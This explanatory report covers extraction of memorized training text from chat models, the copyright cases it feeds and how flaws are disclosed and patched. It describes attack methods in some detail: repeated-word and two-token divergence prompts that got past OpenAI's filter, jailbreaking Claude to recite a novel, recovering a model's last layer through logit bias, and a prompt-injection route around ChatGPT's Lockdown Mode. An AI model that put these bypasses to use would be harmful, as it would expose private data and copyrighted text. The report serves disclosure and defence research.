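The later experiments suggest that much depends on who sues. Kadrey was in a weak position on this point, since researchers could not extract *Sandman Slim* from Llama 3.1 70B. The owner of the Harry Potter copyright could have shown the court nearly a whole novel extracted from the same model.

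The *Kadrey* court also rejected as "nonsensical" the broader claim that a model is automatically an unlawful adaptation of everything in its training data. Lemley and Cooper say that American courts have not yet ruled on the narrower claim that a model is a copy of a particular book it can recite.

Judge Vince Chhabria, who decided *Kadrey*, stressed how little evidence the authors had offered of harm to their sales. He also raised the idea of *market dilution*, in which AI-written books compete with human ones without copying any particular text. If other courts accepted this theory, authors could show market harm without extracting any of their text from a model. The law professor Matthew Sag objects that the passage on dilution was not needed for the decision and that the judge wrote it without hearing arguments on the point. Sag has also filed a brief supporting fair use in the New York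 Times litigation.

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court went much further on extraction, ruling against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. The court found that ChatGPT's reproduction of song lyrics infringed copyright, and that the memorized lyrics inside the model were infringing copies too. Ahmed and colleagues cite the case as an example of extraction with simple prompts, so OpenAI could not easily blame an elaborate attack. OpenAI appealed, and Lemley and Cooper list the appeal as pending in their 2026 article.

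In the same month, an English court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion, holding in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the model was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of model and the courts had different evidence. The Munich court had lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced, while the evidence before the English court included that the weights did not store the pixels of the training images. A court that asked how easily someone could extract the work from each model might have reached both results.

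### The New York Times case and the dispute over forced output

The most closely watched American case is the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023. A court in New York is handling it alongside suits by other news publishers and by book authors. In 2025 the court refused to dismiss claims that some of ChatGPT's outputs were too similar to the plaintiffs' works.

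OpenAI's main reply to the evidence of copied articles is that the Times forced the model to produce them. On its page *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the company accuses the newspaper of going to "elaborate lengths to intentionally manipulate prompts" and says that people do not use ChatGPT this way.

The objection is strong against the claim that ordinary users get free newspaper articles from ChatGPT, because output from a deliberate attack is poor evidence of ordinary use. It is much weaker against the claim that the model has memorized the articles, provided that the prompt does not contain the text. Ahmed and colleagues accept that adversarial use may affect the legal analysis, but point out that no prompt could have extracted the books if the models had not memorized them.

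The extraction methods also differ in how much they force the model. Gemini and Grok continued the Harry Potter novel when the researchers asked them to, although few readers would make so many requests. The researchers had to trick Claude before it would do the same. Fine-tuning goes further because it changes the weights, so the model that reproduces a book is not quite the one the company offers everyone else. A court could reasonably give each of these less weight as evidence of what ordinary customers receive, while treating all of them as evidence of memorization.

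Only the companies have the conversations that would show what ordinary users receive. Law360 reported that in January 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs. OpenAI had opposed the demand as an invasion of its users' privacy.

OpenAI now relies on a sample of the same size. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), the company told the court in October that its expert had found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction in 20 million conversations, and that the publishers' own experts had found similarly tiny rates. OpenAI's figure is about one case per 830,000 conversations. If the sample is representative and the search was thorough, this is strong evidence that people rarely receive copied text by accident or use ChatGPT to get it.

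Even a tiny rate can produce many copies. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models each week. If each had one conversation a week and the rate held, the models would reproduce text verbatim about 1,200 times a week. The figure leaves out near-copies if the expert counted only exact matches, and it doesn't measure how much text a determined person could extract.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the judge to penalise OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused the company of deleting conversation logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their material.

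OpenAI says that the plaintiffs withdrew one of their key studies in October, after the company complained that their lawyers had not disclosed paying for it. OpenAI's page does not name the study. Separately, Cooper says that she published a critique of the disputed fine-tuning study by Liu and colleagues because current or prospective plaintiffs in copyright cases wanted to cite it.

Even undisputed extraction does not prove that a model competes with the book. Cooper distinguishes memorization and extraction from *market substitution*, where people use the copy instead of buying the original. The fine-tuning study recovered scattered fragments, probably for thousands of dollars in total, and its prompts had to be written from the books themselves, so nobody would use this method instead of buying the books. The same reasoning applies to extracting Harry Potter from Claude, which cost about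 $120. The argument is weaker for Gemini, which produced three quarters of the novel for $2.44, less than the price of most new paperbacks, although the text had gaps and pirated copies are easier to find.

The publishers have other arguments besides extraction. In a brief summarised in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they argue that the companies copied whole articles for the same purpose as the originals, to deliver news to readers. They also object to *retrieval*, in which a chatbot fetches articles while answering a question. A chatbot can reproduce a fetched article without having memorized it, so a copied paragraph in a reply does not by itself show extraction. OpenAI accuses the publishers of confusing retrieval with extraction.

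The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It makes a similar distinction, but its conclusion is less favorable to OpenAI. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Wikimedia considers the training of ChatGPT's models probably fair use, but not the chatbot's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them.

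The US government sided with OpenAI on training in a brief filed on 1 September 2026, writing that the public benefits "far outweigh any competitive harm" (Richer, 2026, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case*, Associated Press). The government also wants courts to judge training separately from what a chatbot later shows the public, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. If the judge agrees, evidence of extraction could still help publishers challenge particular outputs, but would help them less in challenging the training itself. The government says its arguments apply equally to book authors (United States, 2026). The brief is only advisory (Insurance Journal, 2026, *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case*).

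On 4 September the Times, OpenAI and Microsoft each asked Judge Sidney Stein for a ruling without a trial. OpenAI relies on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The Times replies that the plaintiffs in those cases never showed that AI outputs competed with their work, and that a New York court should instead follow the Supreme Court and its own appeals court, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). As of 2 November 2026, Stein had not ruled. His decision will determine whether all or part of the case goes to trial in 2027.

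## Reporting a flaw to the provider

Text extracted from a chat model can become evidence in a lawsuit, but it also reveals a flaw that the provider may be able to fix before others exploit it. Security researchers usually handle such findings through *coordinated disclosure*, in which they tell the company privately, give it time to respond, and then publish. The practice comes from ordinary software, where an engineer can often find the faulty code and replace it. It fits chat models less well because no engineer can look up a memorized paragraph in the weights and delete it.

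### Whom to tell

Companies handle security flaws separately from problems with a model's behaviour, so anyone who finds a problem has to decide which kind it is before reporting it. Under the 2024 rules of OpenAI's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, people reported faults in the company's software through Bugcrowd, a firm that runs such schemes. They sent complaints about a model's replies through a web form and research papers to an email address. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its policy on CVE numbers, which engineers use to identify known software flaws. Flaws without a number are harder for other companies to track.

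The repeated-word leak fits both categories because it appeared in the model's replies but exposed data, as a security breach does. In January 2024, Dropbox's engineers found that a variant of the request still worked. They emailed OpenAI, which soon confirmed the security vulnerabilities. Breitenbach and Wood also reported that some short requests kept GPT-4 writing for more than ten minutes, which an attacker could use to tie up the service. OpenAI did not confirm this as a bug but added a time limit.

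A flaw may also affect several companies. Nasr and colleagues sent their results to the developers of every model they had studied, including the open ones. For the book experiments, Ahmed and colleagues notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025. They list acknowledgements from all except xAI.

### What to put in the report

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other companies' software and is a useful guide to what the company considers a good report. OpenAI's reports typically describe the harm the flaw could do, list the affected versions and, where possible, give steps for reproducing it. A security engineer who did not find the flaw checks each report before it goes out.

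A report about a chat model should also include dated transcripts and state how many times the finder tried the prompt and how often it worked. If the finder claims to have extracted training data, the report should explain how they checked this.

Collecting all this takes time. Nasr and his colleagues recognised the training text on 31 July 2023 but did not send OpenAI their draft paper until 30 August. A brief warning in early August, with the measurements to follow, would have told OpenAI nearly a month earlier about a leak that anyone could trigger by typing a sentence. But a provider could easily have dismissed a short message about strange output, since Dropbox's own engineers had taken similar text for hallucination.

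Companies now have more reason to be suspicious of thin reports. GitHub, the code-hosting site, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated submissions (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Under its November 2026 terms, OpenAI has instead begun to multiply the basic reward for high-quality reports. It particularly values a reliable demonstration that isolates the bug and shows when someone can exploit it (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

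### The 90-day custom

The usual 90-day wait comes from Project Zero, a team Google set up in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, including its rivals' products. Before fixed deadlines became common, a company could keep someone who reported a flaw waiting as long as it liked. Others had tried deadlines earlier, including CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which adopted a 45-day period in 2000.

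Project Zero enforced its deadline strictly. In January 2015 it published details of a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release a fix, even though Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that this put customers at risk. But the deadline seems to have made companies work faster. By 2020, Project Zero reported that companies met the 90-day deadline for nearly 98 percent of the flaws it found.

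Since 2021, if a company repairs a flaw within 90 days, Project Zero has normally waited another 30 days before publishing details, so that users have time to install the repair. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company gets seven days to repair it.

Nasr and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues both cite the 2021 policy but adopted only the 90 days. For a model that runs on the provider's own computers, the extra 30 days would add little, because the provider can change the system for everyone at once. But the developer of an open model cannot repair copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

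| Case | Flaw understood | Provider told | Published | Wait | Who chose the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | 31 July 2023 | 30 August 2023 | 28 November 2023 | 90 days | The researchers, following the custom |
| Breitenbach and Wood | 8–9 January 2024 | 24 January 2024 | 19 March 2024 | 55 days | OpenAI asked for 90 days, then agreed to less |
| Ahmed and colleagues | August 2025 | 9 September 2025 | January 2026 | About four months | The researchers, who promised at least 90 days |

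Dropbox published 35 days before the 90-day period ended because OpenAI had responded quickly. By 29 January, five days after the report, OpenAI was blocking the new kind of prompt. In a case like this, 90 days is an upper limit, and both sides can agree to end the period earlier.

The book researchers waited longer than they had promised, but with less apparent effect. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, their procedure still worked on some of the systems. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its app by 29 November, but the researchers do not say that their report was the reason, and companies also retire old models for other reasons. The 90 days amounted to advance notice of publication, since the researchers never made publishing conditional on a repair.

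### What the bounties cover

OpenAI pays well for reports of ordinary security flaws, but its bounty rules are much narrower for failures of the model itself. The sums below come from Pogorelec, SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* and OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025).

| Scheme | What it covers | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Security Bug Bounty | Flaws in OpenAI's software and systems | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
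| Safety Bug Bounty | Certain kinds of abuse, such as hijacked AI agents | $7,500 |
| GPT-5 biology campaign, 2025 | A single prompt that gets answers to ten forbidden biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |

Few people earn close to the top security rewards. In March 2026, the technology news site DIGIT put the average reward over the previous three months at $590.95. OpenAI has since raised its rates. The midpoint of the reward range for medium, high and critical flaws has more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a basic reward of up to $30,000, though only exceptional ones qualify for $100,000.

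OpenAI said it excluded model failures in 2024 because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This is reasonable, since a company that paid for every rude reply would soon have thousands of near-identical claims and no obvious fix for most of them. But the exclusion meant that someone who found a serious failure had less reason to report it. The 2024 rules made only a small exception, under which OpenAI might in "very limited cases" reward academic research on subjects such as model safety and training data.

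On 25 March, OpenAI (2026) launched the Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts some failures that are not conventional security flaws. Eligible findings include text from an attacker that takes control of a user's AI agent and makes it leak the user's private information, model output that reveals OpenAI's proprietary information about reasoning, and ways to evade account bans. Jailbreaks remain excluded, although OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular dangers. To succeed in the GPT-5 campaign on biology, a prompt had to work on all ten questions, from a fresh chat, without setting off the moderation system.

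An attack that hijacks an agent must work at least half the time to qualify. This threshold makes reports easy to check, but it excludes attacks that would still be worth attempting. If an attack works one time in ten and the attempts are independent, someone who tries it on ten users has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

It is hard to tell whether the repeated-word leak would earn a reward today. It involved no agent, and the text that the researchers confirmed was already on the public web, so OpenAI might not treat it as proprietary. OpenAI also considers, case by case, flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Someone reporting the leak could argue that leaked phone numbers harm people and that a filter is a discrete step, but OpenAI could reply that a filter would leave the memorized data in the model.

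Other companies have set different rules for which reports they accept. Under its 2023 criteria for AI products, Google accepted extracted training data only if it was sensitive and not public, so the text that Nasr and colleagues confirmed would not have qualified. Google opened a separate AI bounty in October 2025, with a basic reward of up to $20,000, but asked people to report jailbreaks through its products instead. Microsoft has offered up to $30,000 through the bounty for its Copilot assistant, and its classification of AI vulnerabilities includes reconstructing individual training records. Meta has accepted reports of training data extracted from its Llama models. According to DIGIT, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in 2025 for verified *universal jailbreaks*, which work across many forbidden questions.

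### Safe harbour

Researchers also need to know that the provider will not punish them for testing. Terms of use often forbid what a tester has to try, and a provider that sees thousands of strange prompts may not be able to tell a researcher from an attacker. A *safe harbour* is a provider's promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow its stated rules.

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues called on AI companies to make such a promise in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They argued that researchers were avoiding useful work because they feared being sued or losing their accounts. A few months earlier, the image-generation company Midjourney had banned Reid Southen, an artist who was testing whether its system reproduced frames from films. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

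The proposal has a legal and a technical part. The legal part is a commitment not to sue over good-faith research that follows accepted disclosure practice. The technical part protects researchers' accounts, for example by letting universities vouch for researchers in advance and by giving suspended researchers a fair appeal. The legal commitment would not be enough by itself, because an automated system can end a study by closing an account before any lawyer reviews the case. The proposal would not excuse someone who used research as a cover for misuse.

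Several large companies, including Google, Anthropic and Meta, already protected conventional security research, but it was often unclear whether this protection covered tests of what a model writes. OpenAI went further in its 2024 bounty rules, promising safe harbour for research on model issues even though it would not pay bounties for them. The rules adopt an important part of the proposal, but two of their conditions are awkward for extraction research.

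The first condition requires a tester who comes across other people's data to stop, report the flaw at once and delete every copy. This makes sense for someone who has broken into a customer database, but Nasr and colleagues had to keep and search ChatGPT's output to show that it was training data, and they examined 15,000 outputs for personal details. Taken literally, the rule would have required them to stop the study when they found the first real phone number. It would help to let researchers securely store the minimum needed to verify a leak, provided that they deleted it afterwards.

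OpenAI also requires testers to keep a flaw confidential until its security team authorises publication, which the company "aims" to do within 90 days. A researcher who publishes on day 91 without authorisation has followed Project Zero's 90-day custom but may have lost OpenAI's protection. OpenAI's outbound policy gives the company more freedom when it reports flaws to others. It does not commit to strict timelines, and it may publish without permission if a company is unresponsive or has not acted with appropriate diligence. It would be fairer to let outsiders publish without permission when OpenAI is slow.

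### What to publish and what to withhold

Before publishing a paper, the finder has to decide how much of the attack to include. Nasr and colleagues published the request and long samples of the output. Dropbox published its examples and a program for finding more. Such a program helps attackers as much as it helps companies test their own systems. Breitenbach and Wood say the attack also worked on many popular open models, which OpenAI's filter does not protect.

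The book researchers described their procedure but limited which results they released. They published full comparisons between Claude's output and the original only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are out of copyright. For the Harry Potter novel, they gave only scores and lengths, because publishing the output would have meant publishing most of the book.

What to withhold depends on which part of the attack could cause harm. With a jailbreak, that is usually the prompt or the forbidden answer it produces. With extraction, it may be the output, which may contain someone's address or a copyrighted chapter. Readers can judge most claims from the model's name, the dates, the number of attempts and the method of checking. Without the prompt, though, they cannot rerun the experiment and have to trust the authors more. Sharing the full materials with a few independent reviewers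 would be a reasonable compromise while the attack still works.

### Early publication or delay

The main reason to wait before publishing is that a later repair cannot recover data that has already been extracted, such as a phone number a stranger has copied from a chatbot. The repeated-word request was also cheap and required no expertise, so many people could have used it within hours of publication. Dropbox's experience suggests that even a short delay can help a great deal, since OpenAI needed only five days to block the variant.

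But secrecy doesn't stop other people from finding the same flaw independently. In 2023, Dropbox, Nasr and several people posting online all came across the strange effect of repeated words within about five months. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each week that someone hostile finds a flaw. Over the 13 weeks of a 90-day wait, the risk comes to about 23 percent. Publication would reveal the flaw to everyone at once, so that risk may be worth accepting if the provider is using the time to protect users, but if the provider is doing nothing, users bear the risk for no benefit.

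Publication can also lead to better repairs. Dropbox understood its own strange results only after the November paper. Within six weeks, its engineers had found a gap in OpenAI's new filter and reported it. If Nasr and colleagues had kept their results private, OpenAI might have continued to believe the filter was enough. But a hostile reader could have found the same gap and would not have reported it.

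Nasr and colleagues add that publishing the flaw warns others not to train models on private data and deploy them without extreme safeguards. Even if OpenAI has blocked one particular prompt, a hospital choosing a model for its records needs to know that alignment training can hide memorized text without removing it.

The case for delaying public disclosure is strong while the provider works to block the known attack, and much weaker afterwards. The underlying memorization may remain for years, and keeping it secret would mainly leave customers and the people whose information is in the training data uninformed.

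### Cases that do not fit the custom

If several providers share a flaw, the first one to publish a repair may reveal it to attackers on all the others. Telling every company on the same day, with the same deadline, avoids giving any of them an advantage, but the finder must then decide what to do about the slowest. The book researchers published while some systems were still vulnerable. Waiting for every company would have let a single unresponsive one delay publication indefinitely. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposed a shared centre to pass reports to all affected developers, so that each finder would not have to work out whom to contact.

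Sometimes a flaw is already circulating before the provider receives a report. People were posting ChatGPT's odd responses to repeated words in August 2023, before OpenAI had received the researchers' report. These posts made the trigger public but did not reveal its significance. The finder should then tell the provider at once and might reasonably shorten the wait before publishing, while withholding anything the public has not worked out. A full 90 days makes little sense if attackers are already using the flaw, which is why Project Zero has its seven-day rule.

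A flaw may also be impossible to repair in 90 days. Nasr and colleagues developed their fine-tuning method in late 2023 and early 2024, and wrote in 2025 that it seemed hard to block without significant changes to OpenAI's service. Retraining a large model without the text it has memorized could be even slower and more expensive. A finder who waits for a complete repair might never publish. It is more practical for the provider to add partial protections during the waiting period, and for the finder to then describe the flaw without the details that make it easy to exploit. An extension is reasonable if the provider can name a specific repair and a date.

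Finally, the researchers may *work for a competitor*. Six of the 2025 paper's ten authors, including Nasr, worked at Google DeepMind. The team published on 28 November 2023, and Google announced its Gemini models eight days later. A suspicious reader could see this as an attempt to embarrass OpenAI just before a rival launch.

A fixed waiting period is a good defence against that suspicion. The team had reported the flaw on 30 August, so the waiting period ended on 28 November, and OpenAI had known the date for three months. Others could also check the results, and Dropbox, a paying customer of OpenAI, later extracted training text by a similar method. The team then tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and reported that it leaked training data too. None of this rules out bias in the choice of target, but Project Zero has worked under the same conflict of interest since 2014, and many of its findings have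 made rivals' products safer.

### OpenAI's plan for other people's software

In October 2026, OpenAI proposed a more elaborate procedure for critical flaws in widely used software. It drew on two months of work on flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif found one critical flaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported both of the flaws involved. OpenAI expects AI to find many more. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

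1. The people who maintain the software confirm the flaw with researchers and technical partners, then build and test a repair. They also use advanced AI models to look for ways around the repair and for related flaws.
2. Organisations that protect many users, such as hosting companies, get early notice so that they can prepare.
3. The responders bring in government agencies.
4. Once the plans are settled, the maintainers tell a wider group of distributors and operators.
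5. After releasing the repair, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

The plan has no fixed deadline like Project Zero's 90 days, and OpenAI is asking for advice on how long the waiting periods should be. The responders reconsider the schedule if someone exploits the flaw, if news of it leaks, or if the repair stalls and the risk to users grows. The maintainers decide who hears early by considering whom an organisation protects, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep a secret. Some participants may receive only signs of an attack to look for in their logs, while others receive a working exploit.

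Much of this would be unnecessary for a hosted chat model, because the provider can repair the system without waiting for thousands of website owners to install anything. But searching for ways around a repair would be very useful. If OpenAI had tested its repeated-word filter this way, it might have found the gap before Dropbox did.

With the staged approach, every additional organisation is another possible source of a leak. Word of the PHP flaws got out early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily restricted access to their sites. OpenAI acknowledges that even limited details can reveal a vulnerability. A report about a chat model can often stay between the finder and one company, which makes it easier to keep secret but leaves nobody else able to notice if that company does nothing.

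## What providers change after a report, and whether it holds

OpenAI could block Dropbox's prompts within five days because it only had to change a filter. Retraining the model would have taken far longer. Most known responses to reports about chat models are also quick. The provider changes something around the model, such as a filter, a time limit or the API, or withdraws the model.

### Filters and warnings

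OpenAI's first known response to the repeated-word leak was an input filter, which checks a prompt before the model processes it. Breitenbach and Wood found that the API refused prompts that repeated a single token many times in a row. They write in one passage that OpenAI was already filtering when Nasr and colleagues published in November 2023, but in another that the filtering started afterwards. Their first dated example is from 4 January 2024. If the filter came after the paper, anyone could have copied the request from the paper and used it in the meantime.

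404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that ChatGPT had also begun to flag such requests as a violation of its terms of service and content policy. When Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* repeated the test about a week after the paper came out, ChatGPT warned that the behaviour "may violate our content policy or terms of service" and revealed no training data.

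OpenAI's terms did not mention repetition. They prohibited "any automated or programmatic method to extract data or output", except as permitted through the API. Someone who types one request by hand is not obviously using an automated method, and the researchers had done their work through the API. OpenAI declined to tell Neowin whether requests for repetition were now against its rules.

A warning probably stops many curious users who have read about an attack in the news, but it will not stop someone who is after other people's phone numbers. A vague warning may also put off well-meaning testers, who cannot tell whether they will lose their accounts if they try again.

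### Time limits

Dropbox also complained that a very short request could keep GPT-4 writing for a long time. In one test, Breitenbach and Wood received more than 10,700 tokens, about a third of the model's maximum, in under ten minutes. They estimated that the full reply would have taken half an hour.

At first, such requests ended only because an intermediate server timed out after ten minutes. The engineers could not tell whether the model kept running after that, at OpenAI's expense. OpenAI then set a limit on its own servers, which return a message advising the customer to ask for a shorter reply.

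This limit protects OpenAI's computers from overload but does little to protect training data, because GPT-3.5 typically strayed from its task after a few hundred repetitions, long before reaching any such limit.

### Restrictions on the API

A provider can also remove a feature that an attack depends on. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used two features of commercial APIs to work out secret details of the models behind them. One showed customers the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The other, logit bias, let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose.

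The attack exploits the last step of a language model's calculation. By then the model has condensed the text so far into a list of h numbers, called g. It multiplies this list by a table of weights, W, to get a score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

scores = W · g

In the first Llama models, the width h is between 4,096 and 8,192, and the vocabulary size l is 32,000. Because h is smaller than l, the scores cannot all vary independently. If h were 2 and the vocabulary had three tokens, every possible set of three scores would lie on a single plane. An attacker who collects enough sets of scores can count the dimensions they occupy, which gives h and usually some indication of the model's overall size. With more work, the attacker can also recover W from the same data, except for a mathematical transformation that the attacker cannot determine.

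For under $20, the team recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. It also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the results and asked the team not to publish the GPT-3.5 widths. The researchers had OpenAI's permission for the experiments, and one of them worked there.

Carlini and colleagues considered several defences, most of which would have made the API or the model worse for legitimate customers.

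| Defence | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Customers use it to control what a model writes |
| Let customers only forbid tokens | Supports only some of those uses |
| Forbid using logit bias and seeing probabilities in the same request | The attack still works, at about ten times the cost |
| Add random noise to the scores | Makes the model less useful |
| Limit the number of adjusted requests per prompt | The provider must pool records of all customers' queries, which is a privacy risk |
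| Look for suspicious patterns of queries | Attackers can often evade such detectors |
| Redesign the last layer | Makes the model less efficient |

Google and OpenAI both restricted the use of the two features together, according to the team's web article, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). OpenAI made its change on 3 March 2024, shortly after Google. Anthropic did not need to change anything because it had never offered logit bias.

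If the tenfold estimate is right, recovering the last layer of babbage would now cost about $120 instead of $12, which would hardly deter a competitor. The larger of the two GPT-3.5 jobs, which the team estimated at $8,000 but did not carry out, would cost $80,000. Even so, a higher price may be enough protection, because the researchers saw no immediate practical use for a stolen last layer and the attack cannot easily be extended to the rest of the model.

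The remaining features still revealed other details. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues) showed that 20 token probabilities from a single request were enough to work out which number format a model used for its scores. It reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a less precise format than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

These restrictions also affect people who test models. A second team independently found the flaw that reveals a model's width at about the same time, and suggested that providers might leave it open because it lets outsiders check which model they are using. Providers have mostly added restrictions instead, and some newer models return no probabilities at all. This protects commercial secrets but makes it harder for outsiders to notice that a model has changed.

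### Withdrawing a model

Withdrawing a model stops attacks on it by people who can no longer reach it. The only possible example among the cases here is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic dropped from its app in 2025, but nothing suggests that it did so because of the report that books could be extracted from the model. Ahmed and colleagues extracted the books through the API, and they mention the model's removal only from the app. Withdrawing a model also doesn't show that its replacement is any safer, because a company may train both on the same books.

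The researchers do not say which systems their procedure still worked on when the 90 days ended, so readers cannot tell whether any company tried to block it and failed.

### A flaw in the app

An ordinary software flaw is easier to repair. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits the app's connections to outside servers. It is meant to stop hidden instructions in a document or web page from making ChatGPT send private data to an attacker. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes a way around it that the security company Check Point found. ChatGPT can preview a web page inside a conversation, and the app did not properly confine pop-up windows that the preview opened, so an attacker could steal chat messages.

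OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and the details became public on 5 November. The fault was in the app's rules for pop-up windows, where an engineer could find and correct it, then check that the preview no longer opened unconfined windows. When a language model recites a phone number, its weights contain no comparable rule to correct.

Even so, one repair did not make the preview safe. A week before Check Point's announcement, another company, Parameter Labs, described how a separate flaw in the same feature could let an attacker take over a user's account. Ordinary software can also have several flaws in one place, but engineers can usually tell them apart and repair each one.

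### What happened to the repetition filter

The filter OpenAI introduced against the repeated-word leak targeted single repeated tokens, which matched the attack as Nasr and colleagues had described it. They had reported that words of two or more tokens "never" made ChatGPT stray from its task, so the filter must have looked sufficient.

In early January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood found that long repetitions of certain two-token sequences got past the filter and still made the models produce memorized text. They had discovered the first such sequence by chance during routine security testing.

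GPT-3.5 responded with four sentences that closely matched a software tool's public documentation. The matching parts were 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens long, 112 in total. The engineers argued that a model was extremely unlikely to produce over 100 matching tokens by chance. But these tokens are spread over four sentences, and no single match reaches the 50 tokens that Nasr and colleagues required. Four near-copies from the same page are still good evidence of memorization, especially as one is 43 tokens long.

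GPT-4 produced most of a passage from the Book of Genesis, in wording very close to a particular modern translation, though it did not do so every time. The engineers could not get the same wording by asking GPT-4 directly for one of the verses in every version it knew. The output shows that GPT-4 had memorized the passage, but it is little help in identifying the source, because the Bible is all over the web. A similar request later also produced verses from two other books of the Bible.

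Both results conflict with the academic papers. The 2023 paper said that only one-token words worked, and even the 2025 version by Nasr and colleagues says that the repeated-word attack did not work on GPT-4. The results may differ because the academics left most of the repeating to the model, whereas Dropbox's successful prompts already contained the whole repetition. Another Dropbox test supports this explanation. When the engineers asked GPT-4 to repeat a two-token phrase itself, it kept going without straying, as the 2023 paper would predict. "Never" was therefore true of the requests the academics had tried, but too strong as a general claim.

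Dropbox's findings also complicate the explanation that a model processes a repeated token as if it were the first token of a text, which works best when all the repeated tokens are identical. Repeated sequences of more than one token either trigger the same mechanism in another way or make a model stray from its task for a different reason.

By 29 January, OpenAI was also refusing prompts with longer repeated sequences. The evidence for this wider filter is one refused prompt, whose sequence Dropbox had presumably included in its report. The refusal shows that OpenAI had blocked the reported case, but it is weaker evidence that the filter would catch any sequence of the same kind.

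Checking whether a repair worked takes many attempts, because whether an attack succeeds depends partly on chance. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest success rate reasonably compatible with n failed attempts, which is about 3/n when n is large. Ten failed attempts in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26 percent, and 300 with a rate of up to 1 percent. A journalist who tries a request a few times and sees no training data has learned very little about whether a rare leak remains. Even 300 failed attempts are evidence only about the kind of prompt the tester sent.

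By 2025, Nasr and colleagues considered their attack patched but wrote that the general problem of divergence remained. Google's tests support this for its own models, since Gemini 2.5 models strayed from repetitive tasks more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Breitenbach and Wood warned that companies running open models on their own computers would have to build their own defences.

### Does blocking the attack leave people exposed?

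The researchers who found the ChatGPT leak argued that a filter on repeated words would block an exploit without repairing the vulnerability. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. The model has memorized training text and can reproduce it.
2. A filter, a warning or an API restriction does not remove this text from the weights.
3. Prompts other than the blocked one can bring the text out.
4. People who want the text can find such a prompt at a price they are willing to pay.
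5. The text therefore remains exposed after the provider has blocked the original prompt.

The evidence for the first step is very good for ChatGPT, because the related instruct model could complete most of the longest leaked passages.

A safeguard outside the model leaves memorized text in the weights. Alignment training changes the weights and could teach a model to refuse, but in ChatGPT's case it had left the leaked passages there. Nasr and colleagues cite research showing that models eventually forget memorized text, but that this can take several full passes over new training data. Alignment training is usually far too short for that.

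Dropbox's two-token sequences support the third step, and so does the fine-tuning attack, which involved no repetition. A provider could filter the output instead of the input, by comparing every answer with the training data. This would catch exact copies whichever prompt produced them, and only the provider could build such a filter, since nobody else has the full training data. But it would miss approximate copies, which Daphne Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that models often produce. A looser filter would catch more of these but would also block more legitimate answers, such as a standard software licence that a programmer has asked for.

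The fourth step is the weakest, because it depends on what the text is worth. Nearly all the text that researchers confirmed in ChatGPT's output was already on the public web, and each passage cost them less than a cent. If a filter made each passage a hundred times as expensive, or about 70 cents, anyone who only wanted web text would download a free public collection instead. Someone gathering private contact details for fraud might still pay, and so might a company looking for a rival's confidential documents in a model trained on them.

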